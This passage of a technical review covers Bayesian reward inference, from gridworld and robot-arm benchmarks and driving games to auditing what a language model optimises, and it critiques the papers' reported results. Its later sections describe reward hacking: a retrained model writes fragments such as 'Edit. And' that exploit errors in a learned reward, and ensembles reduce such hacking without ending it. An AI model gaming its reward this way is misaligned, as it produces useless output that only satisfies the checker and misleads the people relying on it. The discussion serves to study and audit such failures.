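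The last condition replaces a demonstrator model. The training tasks supply both the prior over rewards and the likelihood of behaviour, so neither can be wrong as long as the distribution of tasks stays the same. The third condition is an idealisation, because nobody can guarantee that a large network reaches the global minimum.

### A mean without a posterior

The posterior mean comes from the squared error. Suppose that among training tasks in which people went to the café five times, a third of the people preferred the restaurant by 1 and the rest preferred the café by 1. If the network predicts a preference of $x$ for the restaurant, its average loss is

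$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-x)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1-x)^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. That is the mean, and training reaches it without ever computing the probability of one third.

The same prediction could come from quite different beliefs. In the two-box example, SRI would predict a reward of 0 for each box, just as it would for two boxes that are certainly empty. The difference doesn't matter for a robot that maximises its average return and can't learn any more, but it does for one that is cautious or could ask a question. After five lefts in the corridor, an ideal version of SRI would predict a small gain for the new action, but the prediction wouldn't show the possible loss that made the CVaR learner decline it.

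The limitation comes from the loss function. The same tasks could train a network to output a distribution over rewards or goals, much as Mittal and colleagues' forward method does for model parameters. In the café example, a network trained with a logarithmic loss to predict the probability of each preference would learn to output one third.

### How SRI performs

Schwarzer and colleagues first compare SRI with the methods of Shah and colleagues, using that group's benchmark of 14-by-14 gridworlds, each with seven rewarded cells. The demonstrators are optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or one of two kinds that overvalue immediate rewards, and each also has a noisy version. The learners trained on 5,000 tasks, used another 2,000 for validation, and inferred rewards for 1,000 more. Over 30 trials, SRI came close to the maximum return with every type of demonstrator. It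 matched or beat the learned planner in all 12 conditions.

This is good evidence that inverting a learned planner was a poor use of the labels. But in this benchmark the learner sees the demonstrator's complete policy, including what they would do in states they never visit, so the result is weak evidence about inference from a few demonstrations.

Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is a better test of that. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the recordings only showed it reaching towards the goal without touching the object. The score is the fraction by which the distance to the goal has shrunk, averaged over time. SRI's rewards led to a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for a policy trained on the true reward. Three imitation methods scored zero or less, as expected, because they had no training tasks from which to learn what the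 gesture meant.

In a harder test, the arm drew circles around the mirror image of the goal, on the wrong side of the table. The results table shows how SRI's score depended on the amount of training data.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
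| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The largest training set contains 12.8 million labelled states. A simulator that computes the reward can easily label that many, but a household robot would need people to supply the labels. Schwarzer and colleagues leave estimating rewards from sparser signals, such as preferences or facial expressions, to future work.

Picking and placing needs so much data partly because its reward jumps when the object reaches the goal, which also breaks the theorem's continuity condition. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, SRI sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the robot learned to go there. A variant that predicts the goal's coordinates instead of a reward largely avoided this problem. With only 80 tasks, it scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.76 on picking and placing. However, it needs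 a policy that can already reach any given goal, and it works only if the aim can be described by a few numbers.

The larger drawback may be that the method relies on people behaving the same way in use as they did in training. A network trained on the mirrored circles has learned that people indicate the opposite of where they want the arm to go. If someone then circled the goal itself, the network would presumably send the arm to the wrong side of the table, and its output would contain no warning.

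### Inferring the demonstrator's limits as well

The Bayesian alternative is to put several planners in the model and infer the planner jointly with the reward:

$$p(r, \text{planner} \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r, \text{planner})\,p(r)\,p(\text{planner}).$$

Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the café-goer considering everything and considering only what is in sight. A short-sighted person goes to the café 88% of the time, whichever place they prefer. After five visits, the learner assigns a probability of one third to the person preferring the restaurant, compared with 0.005% when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Owain Evans and colleagues with using this approach in 2015 to account for short-sighted planning and the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

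*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) computes a posterior over how many steps ahead someone plans and how many observations they remember. Its simulated agents face a tree of hidden rewards, lose 1 point for each reward they reveal, and then choose a path. Three planning depths and two memory sizes give only six combinations, so the posterior can be computed exactly. In a tree two levels deep, all six combinations produce the same behavior, so each one's probability stays at one sixth. In a tree five levels deep, the true combination received an average probability of 0.78 and was ranked most probable 88% of the time. A network trained to approximate this posterior picked the right combination only 46% of the time in the same tree, although it still identified which trees would be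 most informative.

The rewards in this study follow known rules, so it addresses only the planner half of the joint problem. The same is true of *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which infers what simulated drivers fail to notice and leaves joint inference with rewards to future work. Such results could still provide the prior over planners for a second task with an unknown reward. If earlier puzzles had raised the probability that the café-goer was short-sighted to 90%, the restaurant's probability after five café visits would be 47%, which removes the false confidence but leaves the person's preference uncertain.

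Joint inference also takes more computation. With ten candidate goals and six combinations of limits, the learner has 60 planning problems to solve instead of ten. The list of planners can be incomplete, just as a list of goals can. The advantage of joint inference over SRI is that it needs no labelled examples of people like the demonstrator and can combine evidence from different situations.

Dubey and colleagues focus mainly on choosing an environment that separates the hypotheses, and this choice matters for inferring rewards too. Suppose the person later visits a street where a similar café and restaurant are both in sight, and chooses the restaurant twice. Starting again from even odds on short-sightedness, the joint learner now assigns a 96% probability that the person prefers the restaurant. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still assigns a 99.8% probability that they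 prefer the café, given the same seven observations.

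## Acting under uncertainty about the reward: driving games and the imitation gap

A learner can plan using only the posterior mean of the reward if it wants the highest average return, knows the transition probabilities and will learn nothing more before it finishes. The rest of the posterior matters when one of these conditions fails, or when another agent's behaviour depends on the unknown reward.

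### When the mean is not enough

A learner may want a policy that is reliable and not just good on average. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion, which requires a policy's regret to stay below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Regret is the return that the policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward.

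After five lefts in the corridor, a learner that plans for the mean reward takes the new action, despite a 5.6% chance that reward C is true, in which case the regret is 10. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 5\%$, taking the action fails the criterion, while declining passes because its regret never exceeds 1. Any threshold of this kind makes the objective nonlinear in the reward, so the best action can differ between two posteriors with the same mean.

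Planning with the mean can also go wrong when the unknown reward is another driver's. Suppose an oncoming driver is equally likely to go straight or to turn left across the robot's path. The average of the two destinations might be a building on the corner, so a robot that planned for that average would prepare for a move no driver makes.

Finally, the robot may find out more before it has to commit. Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, describe a car approaching a pedestrian in the middle of the road, who may keep walking or turn back. The car needs a plan for each possible goal $g$, but the plans must begin identically, because it doesn't yet know which one applies:

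$$\min_{u}\ \sum_g p(g)\,J(u_g, h_g) \quad \text{with} \quad u_{g,t} = u_{g',t}\ \text{ for all } t < t_b.$$

Here $u_g$ is the car's plan if the pedestrian's goal is $g$, $h_g$ is the pedestrian's best response to that plan, and $J$ is the car's cost. The plans may differ from the branching time $t_b$ onward, when the goal is assumed to become known. If $t_b$ is the first step, the car has a separate plan for each goal from the start and must choose one while the goal is still uncertain. If $t_b$ is the last step, the car has a single plan that must be safe for every goal, which usually means braking hard.

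Suppose passing on the left has a penalty of 1 if the pedestrian keeps walking and 100 if they turn back, while stopping has a penalty of 10 either way. If both are equally likely, passing has an average penalty of 50.5. Slowing down has a penalty of 3 if the pedestrian's goal becomes clear in time and 15 if it doesn't, so it is better than stopping if the chance of finding out in time is above about 42%.

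Peters and colleagues in effect set that chance to 100%, although they re-estimate the branching time and plan again as the car moves. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) keeps the same assumption. The car benefits from information it expects to receive, but it doesn't act to get more. Planning for the effect of its own actions on its beliefs is generally intractable in these games.

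### Learning a prior over other drivers' goals

A contingency plan needs a probability for each possible goal. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on recordings of earlier interactions to estimate these probabilities, without labels for the drivers' goals.

Two drivers at an intersection can be modeled as players in a game. Each wants to reach a goal with little effort and without coming too close to the other car. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can lower their cost by changing only their own trajectory. One driver is a robot that knows the form of both cost functions but not the other driver's goal, which is a point on the map. Inferring that goal from the other driver's movements is an inverse game. Evaluating each candidate goal requires solving a game instead of a planning problem.

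To generate an interaction, the model draws a list of numbers $z$ from a standard Gaussian. A network called the decoder turns $z$ into a goal, and a game solver turns the goal into trajectories. The recording $y$ is those trajectories plus Gaussian noise. A second network, the encoder, takes a recording and outputs a Gaussian $q(z \mid y)$ over the values of $z$ that may have produced it. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the evidence lower bound, with $z$ in place of the reward.

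After training, decoding draws from the standard Gaussian gives the learned prior over goals, and decoding draws from the encoder's Gaussian gives the posterior for a particular driver.

A Gaussian over $z$ can still produce a two-peaked posterior over goals. Suppose $z$ is a single number, and the decoder has learned to output "left" when $z$ is negative and "straight" when it is positive, so no draw gives a destination between the two. If the encoder returns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each goal has a probability of 50%. If it returns a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, "straight" has a probability of 98%.

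Training requires the derivative of the game's solution with respect to the goal, much as MandRIL requires the derivative of expected visits with respect to the reward. Jain and colleagues get it from the equations that hold at an equilibrium, so they don't need to differentiate through the solver's steps. For example, a lone driver with goal $g$ who chooses $x$ to minimise $(x-g)^2 + x^2$ satisfies $4x - 2g = 0$. If $g$ rises by 1, $x$ must rise by 0.5 to keep the equation true, so the derivative is 0.5. In the full problem, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations for the derivatives.

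Training took about 14 hours on 560 simulated interactions. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (2024), an earlier version of the work, divides these into 34,600 overlapping 15-step recordings. Once trained, the robot doesn't need the game solver for inference and draws 1,000 goals from the posterior in about 7 milliseconds.

### Collisions at the intersection

The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the goal that best explains the other driver's movements and ignores the prior. Before the driver reaches the intersection, many goals explain the movements equally well, so the estimate is nearly arbitrary. In one run, the estimated goal stayed straight ahead of the driver, so the robot drove on and the two cars collided when the other car turned left.

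Jain and colleagues support their claim of more accurate inference with runs like this one and maps of the likelihood, not with an average error in the inferred goals. Their evidence on safety is more direct. They ran 1,500 simulated trials to compare several ways of using the same recordings. The table shows how often the cars collided when the other driver turned left.

| What the robot plans with | Other driver arrives first | Robot arrives first |
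|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| MAP estimate from the posterior | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| One draw from the learned prior, never updated | 17.83% | 7.59% |

A "collision" here means that the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the true goal.

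Most of the improvement came from combining the learned prior with the observed movements, and a MAP estimate was enough to get it. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 trials, with no collisions for the full posterior, one for the MAP estimate and 22 for maximum likelihood with a random start. The percentages in the second column are consistent with 580 trials, with 5, 13 and 44 collisions respectively. The evidence for planning with the full posterior instead of its peak is therefore a difference of about nine collisions across the two columns.

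When the cars arrived almost together, the MAP planner was less efficient because both cars would accelerate and then both would brake. Planning with the full posterior also avoided this problem. When the other driver went straight, however, the MAP planner had the lowest costs, because the full posterior sometimes made the robot cautious in case the other driver turned.

A separate test checked whether the posterior stays wide when it should. One car follows another on a single-lane road, and the learner infers the rear driver's preferred speed. If the front car is slow, the rear driver's behavior shows only that they want to go at least that fast. The learned prior closely matched the two-peaked distribution used to generate the drivers. The posterior was narrow when the road ahead was clear, and wide with two peaks when the front car was in the way. Jain and colleagues show this for selected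 cases and don't measure calibration.

The robot could also use a camera image. In one version of the intersection, 20% of the vehicles were trucks, which had to go straight, and cars turned left half the time. Before a vehicle moves, the probability that it will go straight is 60%. Seeing that it is a truck raises this to 100%, and seeing that it is a car lowers it to 50%. With images, the collision rate for left-turning cars fell from 1.73% to 0.58%, which may be a difference of only two collisions. A clearer benefit was that the robot stopped steering away from trucks needlessly.

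This method comes closer than PEMIRL to a learned prior with a full posterior, because the robot plans with the posterior instead of a single draw from it. But each network has a single set of weights, so the method is empirical Bayes, and the robot's plans don't account for uncertainty about whether 560 interactions were enough to learn the prior. The decoder also assigns one goal to each $z$, and the planner reduces the 1,000 sampled goals to two groups.

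The learning problem is also much smaller than MandRIL's. The cost function is written by hand, and only the two coordinates of the goal are unknown. The simulated drivers solve the same game the robot uses to interpret them, and their goals come from the same distribution in training and testing. The prior would probably give almost no probability to a U-turn, which was not among the training goals.

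### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

At the intersection, the robot only had to wait for the other driver to reveal a goal. Sometimes the learner has to act to get information, and demonstrations don't show how. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit from people. A robot without a sense of touch should turn a doubtful fruit around and look at it from all sides, but no demonstrator does this, because people can feel whether a fruit is ripe.

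The main test is a version of a classic puzzle with two doors. One hides gold, worth +10, and the other a tiger, worth −100. The demonstrator knows where the tiger is and always opens the door with the gold, but the learner doesn't know. Someone who watched many demonstrations without realising that the demonstrator knew would think the doors were picked at random. Copying that apparently random behaviour gives an average reward of −45. The learner can also listen for the tiger, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the correct door 85% of the time.

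The right amount of listening depends on its cost. Let the lead be the number of times the learner has heard the tiger behind one door minus the number for the other. Ignoring discounting, the best rules are:

| Cost of listening once | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Listen until the lead is three |
| 5 | Listen until the lead is two |
| 10 | Listen once, then open a door |
| 40 | Open a door at random |

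The demonstrator never listens, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about this cost. Ordinary IRL may penalise every state the demonstrator didn't visit, which would discourage the learner from listening. Vuorio and colleagues therefore ask the designer for a prior on the cost of exploring. Their method, BIG, has three phases.

The first infers a reward from the demonstrations while allowing for a hidden context $c$, such as the tiger's location, that the demonstrator could see. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$. BIG learns the expected discounted total of each feature after an action, $\Psi(s,a,c)$, from the demonstrations and a simulator. The Q-value is then $w \cdot \Psi(s,a,c)$, so evaluating new weights takes a multiplication instead of solving a planning problem. Since the best behaviour depends on the weights, BIG alternates between updating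 $w$ and $\Psi$. The likelihood is the Boltzmann model, averaged over the contexts that could explain each demonstration. A Laplace approximation gives a Gaussian posterior over $w$.

Ignoring the context can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a walker dislikes mud but takes a muddy path nine days out of ten because the bridge is closed. A learner that doesn't know about the closures may conclude that the walker likes mud. In a small environment with this structure, BIG learned a reward that led to the same returns as the true one. A learner that didn't infer the context learned a reward that didn't distinguish between the two routes, and the resulting policy did worse.

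In the second phase, BIG rescales the inferred rewards to a fixed range and adds the designer's prior for the states where exploring is allowed. The third phase trains a policy that takes account of its own uncertainty about the context. After each observation $s'$, the learner updates

$$p(c \mid \text{history}, s') \propto p(s' \mid s, a, c)\; p(c \mid \text{history}),$$

and it chooses actions for their effect on this belief as well as for their immediate reward. This is the calculation that contingency games avoid. It gives listening a value even though listening never earns anything directly.

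In the tiger puzzle, BIG listened more and found the gold more often as the prior assigned a higher reward to exploring. When the prior made listening worth as much as the gold, BIG never opened a door. In a larger maze with image observations, a middle range of priors produced about as much exploration as a hand-written reward. Without the prior, the learner began by choosing a door at random.

These results show that BIG follows its prior, but they don't show that a designer would choose a good one. Vuorio and colleagues also gave the learner the set of states meant for exploring and an exact rule for updating its belief about the context. Earlier tasks might supply the missing penalty for listening if some of their demonstrators had also been unsure and had stopped to listen.

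Although Vuorio and colleagues call BIG fully Bayesian, its uncertainty about the reward does not affect how it acts. The learner never observes a reward, so only the mean reward matters. A prior that spreads the penalty for listening evenly between 0 and 10 leads to the same policy as a known penalty of 5. The mean of the Laplace posterior is also its MAP estimate, so BIG acts on a point estimate of the reward. Its distribution over the context does affect how it acts, because the learner can still find out where the tiger is.

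### Choosing which demonstration to request

If the learner can ask the demonstrator for help, uncertainty about the reward also becomes something it can act on. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues let the learner choose the state from which the next demonstration starts. The expected information gain of a starting state $s_0$ is

$$\text{EIG}(s_0) = H(\tau \mid s_0, D) - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p(r \mid D)}\left[H(\tau \mid s_0, r)\right],$$

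where $H$ is entropy. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the demonstrator will do. The second is the part that would remain even if it knew the reward, because the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes or has no preference.

In the corridor after two lefts, suppose the learner can request one more step from the same place, or put the demonstrator next to the new action and see whether they take it. A third option is a jail cell where both available actions are equally good under every reward. With natural logarithms, the three requests compare as follows:

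| Starting place | Uncertainty about the action | Remaining if the reward were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.528 | 0.444 | 0.084 |
| Next to the new action | 0.635 | 0.278 | 0.357 |
| Jail cell | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Asking about the new action gives about four times as much information as another step in the corridor, and the answer determines what the learner does. There is a 67% chance that the demonstrator takes the action. That would practically rule out C, so the learner would take the action too and get a payoff of 1. Otherwise, the learner declines and gets 0. The request is therefore worth 0.67 on average, before counting the demonstrator's time.

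In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule that chooses queries based only on uncertainty about the action. When Bajgar, Gould and colleagues tested it on a grid containing a jail, this criterion led the learner to query the jail cell every time, and it learned nothing useful. Learners that used information gain found an optimal policy within ten requests in all 16 runs. BALI's rule for when to ask a question has a weakness similar to that of the 2023 rule.

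### A guarantee for the learner's policy

Trying to learn the whole reward can waste requests for demonstrations. If one action is certainly better than another, the learner doesn't need to know by how much. Seeking information about the policy's regret can also fail. Suppose one action gives 0 and two others give +50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of those two is which. It takes the safe action, so its regret is certainly 50. It has nothing more to learn about its regret, although one demonstration could show which action gives +50.

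The paper's method, PAC-EIG, instead compares the learner's chosen action in each state with every alternative. It classifies each alternative as no better than the chosen action, better by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, or better by at least that much. It then requests the demonstration that should reveal most about these classes. The factor $1-\gamma$ allows for repeated mistakes, since losing $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step adds up to $\varepsilon$.

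As long as no policy meets the PAC criterion, there is some state where the learner's action may be the best one but may also be much worse than an alternative. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves differently in the two cases, so a demonstration there gives at least a minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty about the classes is finite, so the learner must eventually meet the criterion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the expected number of requests is at most

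$$\frac{4\ln(3)\,k^3(k-1)^4 n^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}.$$

Earlier guarantees assumed a perfect demonstrator, who reveals an optimal action in each state the first time the learner sees it, but the new guarantee allows the demonstrator to make mistakes. It also doesn't require the learner to identify the reward, because potential shaping doesn't change any policy's regret.

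The bound is far too loose to use for budgeting requests. For a 10-by-10 grid with five actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it gives about nine trillion requests. In the experiment with these settings, the best method met the criterion by request 50. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight, and emphasise that the learner can't get stuck on a useless request.

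The successful method was a variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the learner expects to visit. Plain PAC-EIG, which the theorem covers, did about as well as seeking information about the whole reward. The weighting helped because episodes could begin in only two places, so much of the grid was irrelevant. On an 8-by-8 grid where episodes could begin anywhere, learning about the reward and learning about regret worked about equally well. An older rule, in which the learner asks about the states with the highest plausible regret, did about as well as both.

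The probability in the guarantee comes from the learner's own posterior, so it depends on the demonstrator model. In the café example, the learner that was 99.995% sure of the wrong preference would have met the PAC criterion with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01\%$ and would have had no reason to request another demonstration.

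## The Alignment Auditor: inferring what a language model optimises

Researchers can also apply reward inference to a language model, using the text it writes as the demonstrations. Developers know which reward they trained a model on, but the model may have learned a slightly different one, such as avoiding rude words even when its text stops making sense. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a posterior over the rewards that could explain a model's outputs, so an auditor can see how much uncertainty remains about the model's objective.

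### Pairs of completions as demonstrations

The state is a prompt and the action is a whole completion, after which the episode ends. An action's Q-value is then just its reward, so there is no planning problem to solve. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the completion $o$:

$$R_\theta(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o).$$

The features are the language model's activations, averaged over the completion and then frozen. The prompt isn't an input to the reward, so a completion gets the same reward whatever question it answers.

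The Boltzmann likelihood would require a sum over every possible completion, so Bou and colleagues use pairs of completions instead. For each prompt, one completion, $o^+$, comes from the model under audit, and the other, $o^-$, comes from a baseline version without the training that the auditor wants to understand. The likelihood treats $o^+$ as the preferred completion and uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same comparison formula as in MAVRL, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$.

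This formula suits the way Bou and colleagues trained the audited models, which was reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. If the reference is the baseline $\pi_B$ and the penalty has weight $c$, the best possible policy for prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_E(o \mid x) = \frac{\pi_B(o \mid x)\, e^{R(o)/c}}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose someone shuffles a pair and asks which completion came from the trained model. The terms $\pi_B$ and $Z$ cancel in the odds between the two answers, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula with $\alpha = 1/c$. The likelihood is therefore correct if training reached its optimum.

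The same derivation shows that the inferred reward explains only the difference between the two models. If both flatter the user equally, the pairs contain no evidence of the flattery. The method also requires access to the baseline model.

The prior on $\theta$, the weights of a small reward head, is a Gaussian centred on zero. Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, fitted by maximising the evidence lower bound. Unlike AVRIL, their method computes the likelihood of the data under rewards sampled from this approximate posterior, so the likelihood term depends on the whole distribution. But the distribution covers only the reward head's weights, and the rest of the network stays fixed.

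### Recovering a known reward

To test the method, Bou and colleagues trained models to score lower on a toxicity classifier, so the true reward was known. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters and wrote continuations of about 20 tokens. A second experiment used a helpfulness score. The table gives results for two Llama models. AUROC is the chance that the inferred reward ranks a random good text above a random bad one. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

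| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| AUROC, single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Calibration error, single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |

The inferred reward clearly tracks toxicity, and more closely in the larger model. Ranking only three quarters of the pairs correctly isn't necessarily a failure, because both completions are often harmless, and even the true reward would then be little help in telling which model wrote which.

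The pairwise calibration figures are harder to trust. For the 1B model on toxicity, Bou and colleagues also report a Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.053. Every wrongly ranked pair has a squared error of at least 0.25, because the prediction gave the right answer a probability below one half. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the score should be at least 0.062. The error rate and the Brier score therefore can't both describe the same pairs with yes-or-no labels.

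These tests also evaluate predicted comparisons, not whether the posterior's intervals contain the true reward, which the gridworld tests of QVIRL measured. The toxicity classifier isn't a weighted sum of the model's features, so there is no true $\theta$ to compare with. Bou and colleagues could still have checked how often the classifier's score for a new text, suitably rescaled, fell inside the posterior's interval for that text.

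### Why the posterior always shrinks

The audit's second stage tries to reduce the ambiguity measured in the first. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They track the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which falls as the posterior narrows. For the 1B model on toxicity it reached −897, compared with −196 when they fitted the posterior in a single round. They interpret the fall as evidence that the reward is becoming identifiable, and say that an expanding posterior would indicate conflicting evidence or a misspecified reward.

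But with this likelihood the posterior can't expand, apart from errors in the fitting. At the maximum of the evidence lower bound, the variance of weight $j$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{0,j}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]\Delta\phi_{ij}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{0,j}^2$ is the variance before the round, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$, and $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference in feature $j$ between its completions. The sum is never negative, whichever completion the data favour. With $\alpha$ and the feature difference both equal to 1, a pair predicted at 50% adds 0.25 to the inverse variance, and a pair predicted at 99% adds 0.01. Contradictory evidence keeps predictions near 50%, so it narrows the posterior *faster* than consistent evidence does.

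The comparison with a single round is also puzzling, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in one batch or five. If both runs used the same pairs, the gap in log-determinant must come from the fitting procedure, perhaps because five rounds of 3,000 optimiser steps shrink the variances further than one round does. If the single round used fewer pairs, the gap shows only that more data narrows the posterior. If the reward head has 2,048 weights, the usual width of this Llama model, the gap of 701 means a typical weight's variance is only 29% lower.

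### Using the uncertainty, and then dropping it

The second stage also uses the posterior to flag inputs where the inferred reward may be unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected completions. The variance of the inferred reward detected them with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. The posterior mean reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, while the toxicity classifier's score was barely better than guessing.

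They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation is built in, because the variance of a linear reward with independent weights is

$$\text{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2.$$

Bou and colleagues standardise the features so that the average training text sits at zero. The variance is therefore a weighted squared distance from that average, and this holds even under the prior, before any pairs are used. A high variance is a useful warning that a text is unusual. A plain distance measure might work as well and needs no reward inference, but the comparison didn't include one.

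The third stage retrains the baseline model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the posterior mean as the reward. With the posterior from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as far as it did with the true reward. With the round-one posterior, the model learned to exploit errors in the learned reward, which is called reward hacking, by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" that are not toxic but don't answer anything.

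PPO used only the mean of the round-one posterior, so the posterior's width could not have affected training, although Bou and colleagues blame it for the failure. The mean came from a fifth of the data, and a point estimate fitted to the same data might well have failed in the same way. A better test of the posterior would subtract a penalty for variance from the reward. The fragments are probably unusual enough to have a high variance, so the penalty might have discouraged them.

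### AVA: a reward after every token

The auditor gives one reward to a whole completion, whereas AVA, the method in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, gives one after every token. Its state is the text so far and its action is the next token. AVA learns from human data to train a model rather than to audit one. A transformer with two output heads produces the Q-values and the mean and standard deviation of each reward. One version learns from good texts alone. Another learns from pairs of chosen and rejected texts, and adds terms that make the rejected text less likely and raise the chosen text's final reward above that of the rejected one.

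With a 140-million-parameter model, the paired version ranked 74.8% of helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 67.6% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The gains were often smaller elsewhere. On harmlessness with GPT-2, for example, the scores were 70.3% and 70.0%. The gains also made little difference after PPO. On helpfulness, 97.2% of comparisons between the two resulting models were ties.

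More surprisingly, the version that learned only from good texts came first in two of six accuracy tests. But in five of the six, it has the same accuracy, to two decimal places, as a variant that also used rejected texts, so one of those rows may be a copying error.

Like AVRIL, AVA uses a single Q-function, so the width of its reward distribution depends on a weight that the user sets. The experiments measure accuracy and win rates, which do not test that width. PPO again uses only the mean reward.

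### An ensemble in place of a posterior

Another option is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a process reward model, which estimates after each step of a solution the probability that the final answer will be correct. Its method, BayesianPRM, learns from how many of 16 attempts to finish each partial solution succeeded. It therefore needs no model of a demonstrator, and anyone can check its "reward" against the true value by running more attempts. *rePIRL* (2026) is closer to inverse reinforcement learning because it infers step rewards from expert solutions, but it learns a single reward function.

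BayesianPRM has 20 small reward heads on one shared language model. A further network decides how much to trust each head at each step. It trains towards weights proportional to

$$p(K \mid N, r_m)^{1/\beta_1},$$

where $K$ is the number of successes in $N$ attempts and $r_m$ is head $m$'s predicted success rate. Bayes' rule with equal prior weights corresponds to $\beta_1 = 1$. Qiao and colleagues use 0.05, which counts every attempt 20 times. Suppose two heads predict 50% and 60%, and 8 of 16 attempts succeed. Bayes' rule gives the first head a weight of 58%, but the training target is 99.9%.

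BayesianPRM then shifts weight towards heads that predict lower rewards, because the model solving problems at test time may be weaker than the one that made the training attempts. This shift is better understood as deliberate caution than as a second Bayesian update, as Qiao and colleagues describe it, since a low prediction isn't evidence that the prediction is right.

Across four benchmarks, BayesianPRM had an average calibration error of 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard process reward model. When each method picked the best of 16 answers, accuracy was 55.0% for the standard model, 55.4% for a plain average of the heads and 56.5% for BayesianPRM, so most of the gain came from the weighting. The calibration test measured only the final prediction, so it doesn't show whether the spread of the 20 heads matches the real uncertainty.

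Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat an ensemble as a finite sample from a distribution over rewards. They derive a cautious reward,

$$\tilde r = -c \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/c}\right],$$

which approaches the ensemble's mean when $c$ is large and its lowest prediction when $c$ is small. For a Gaussian it equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2c$, so it depends on an accurate variance. With five independent samples, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%. The same formula gives 32% for 20.

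Ensemble members also aren't usually independent samples from the posterior. For example, if one unknown weight has a prior variance of 1 and is measured once with noise variance 1, its posterior variance is 0.5. If every member fits the measurement exactly, the variance across members is zero. If each member is also pulled towards its own random draw from the prior, it settles halfway between the draw and the measurement, which gives a variance of 0.25. Adding fresh noise to each member's copy of the measurement as well restores the correct 0.5. BayesianPRM gives each head a fixed random network that plays a role similar to the prior draw, but all the heads train on the same success counts.

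Adding members to an ensemble can't fix an error that they all share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because their members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes related work in which varying small adapters inside the network protected against reward hacking better than varying only a final linear layer. BayesianPRM's heads all use the same internal representation, so their predictions can't differ over something it leaves out, and the Alignment Auditor's posterior over a single layer has the same limitation.

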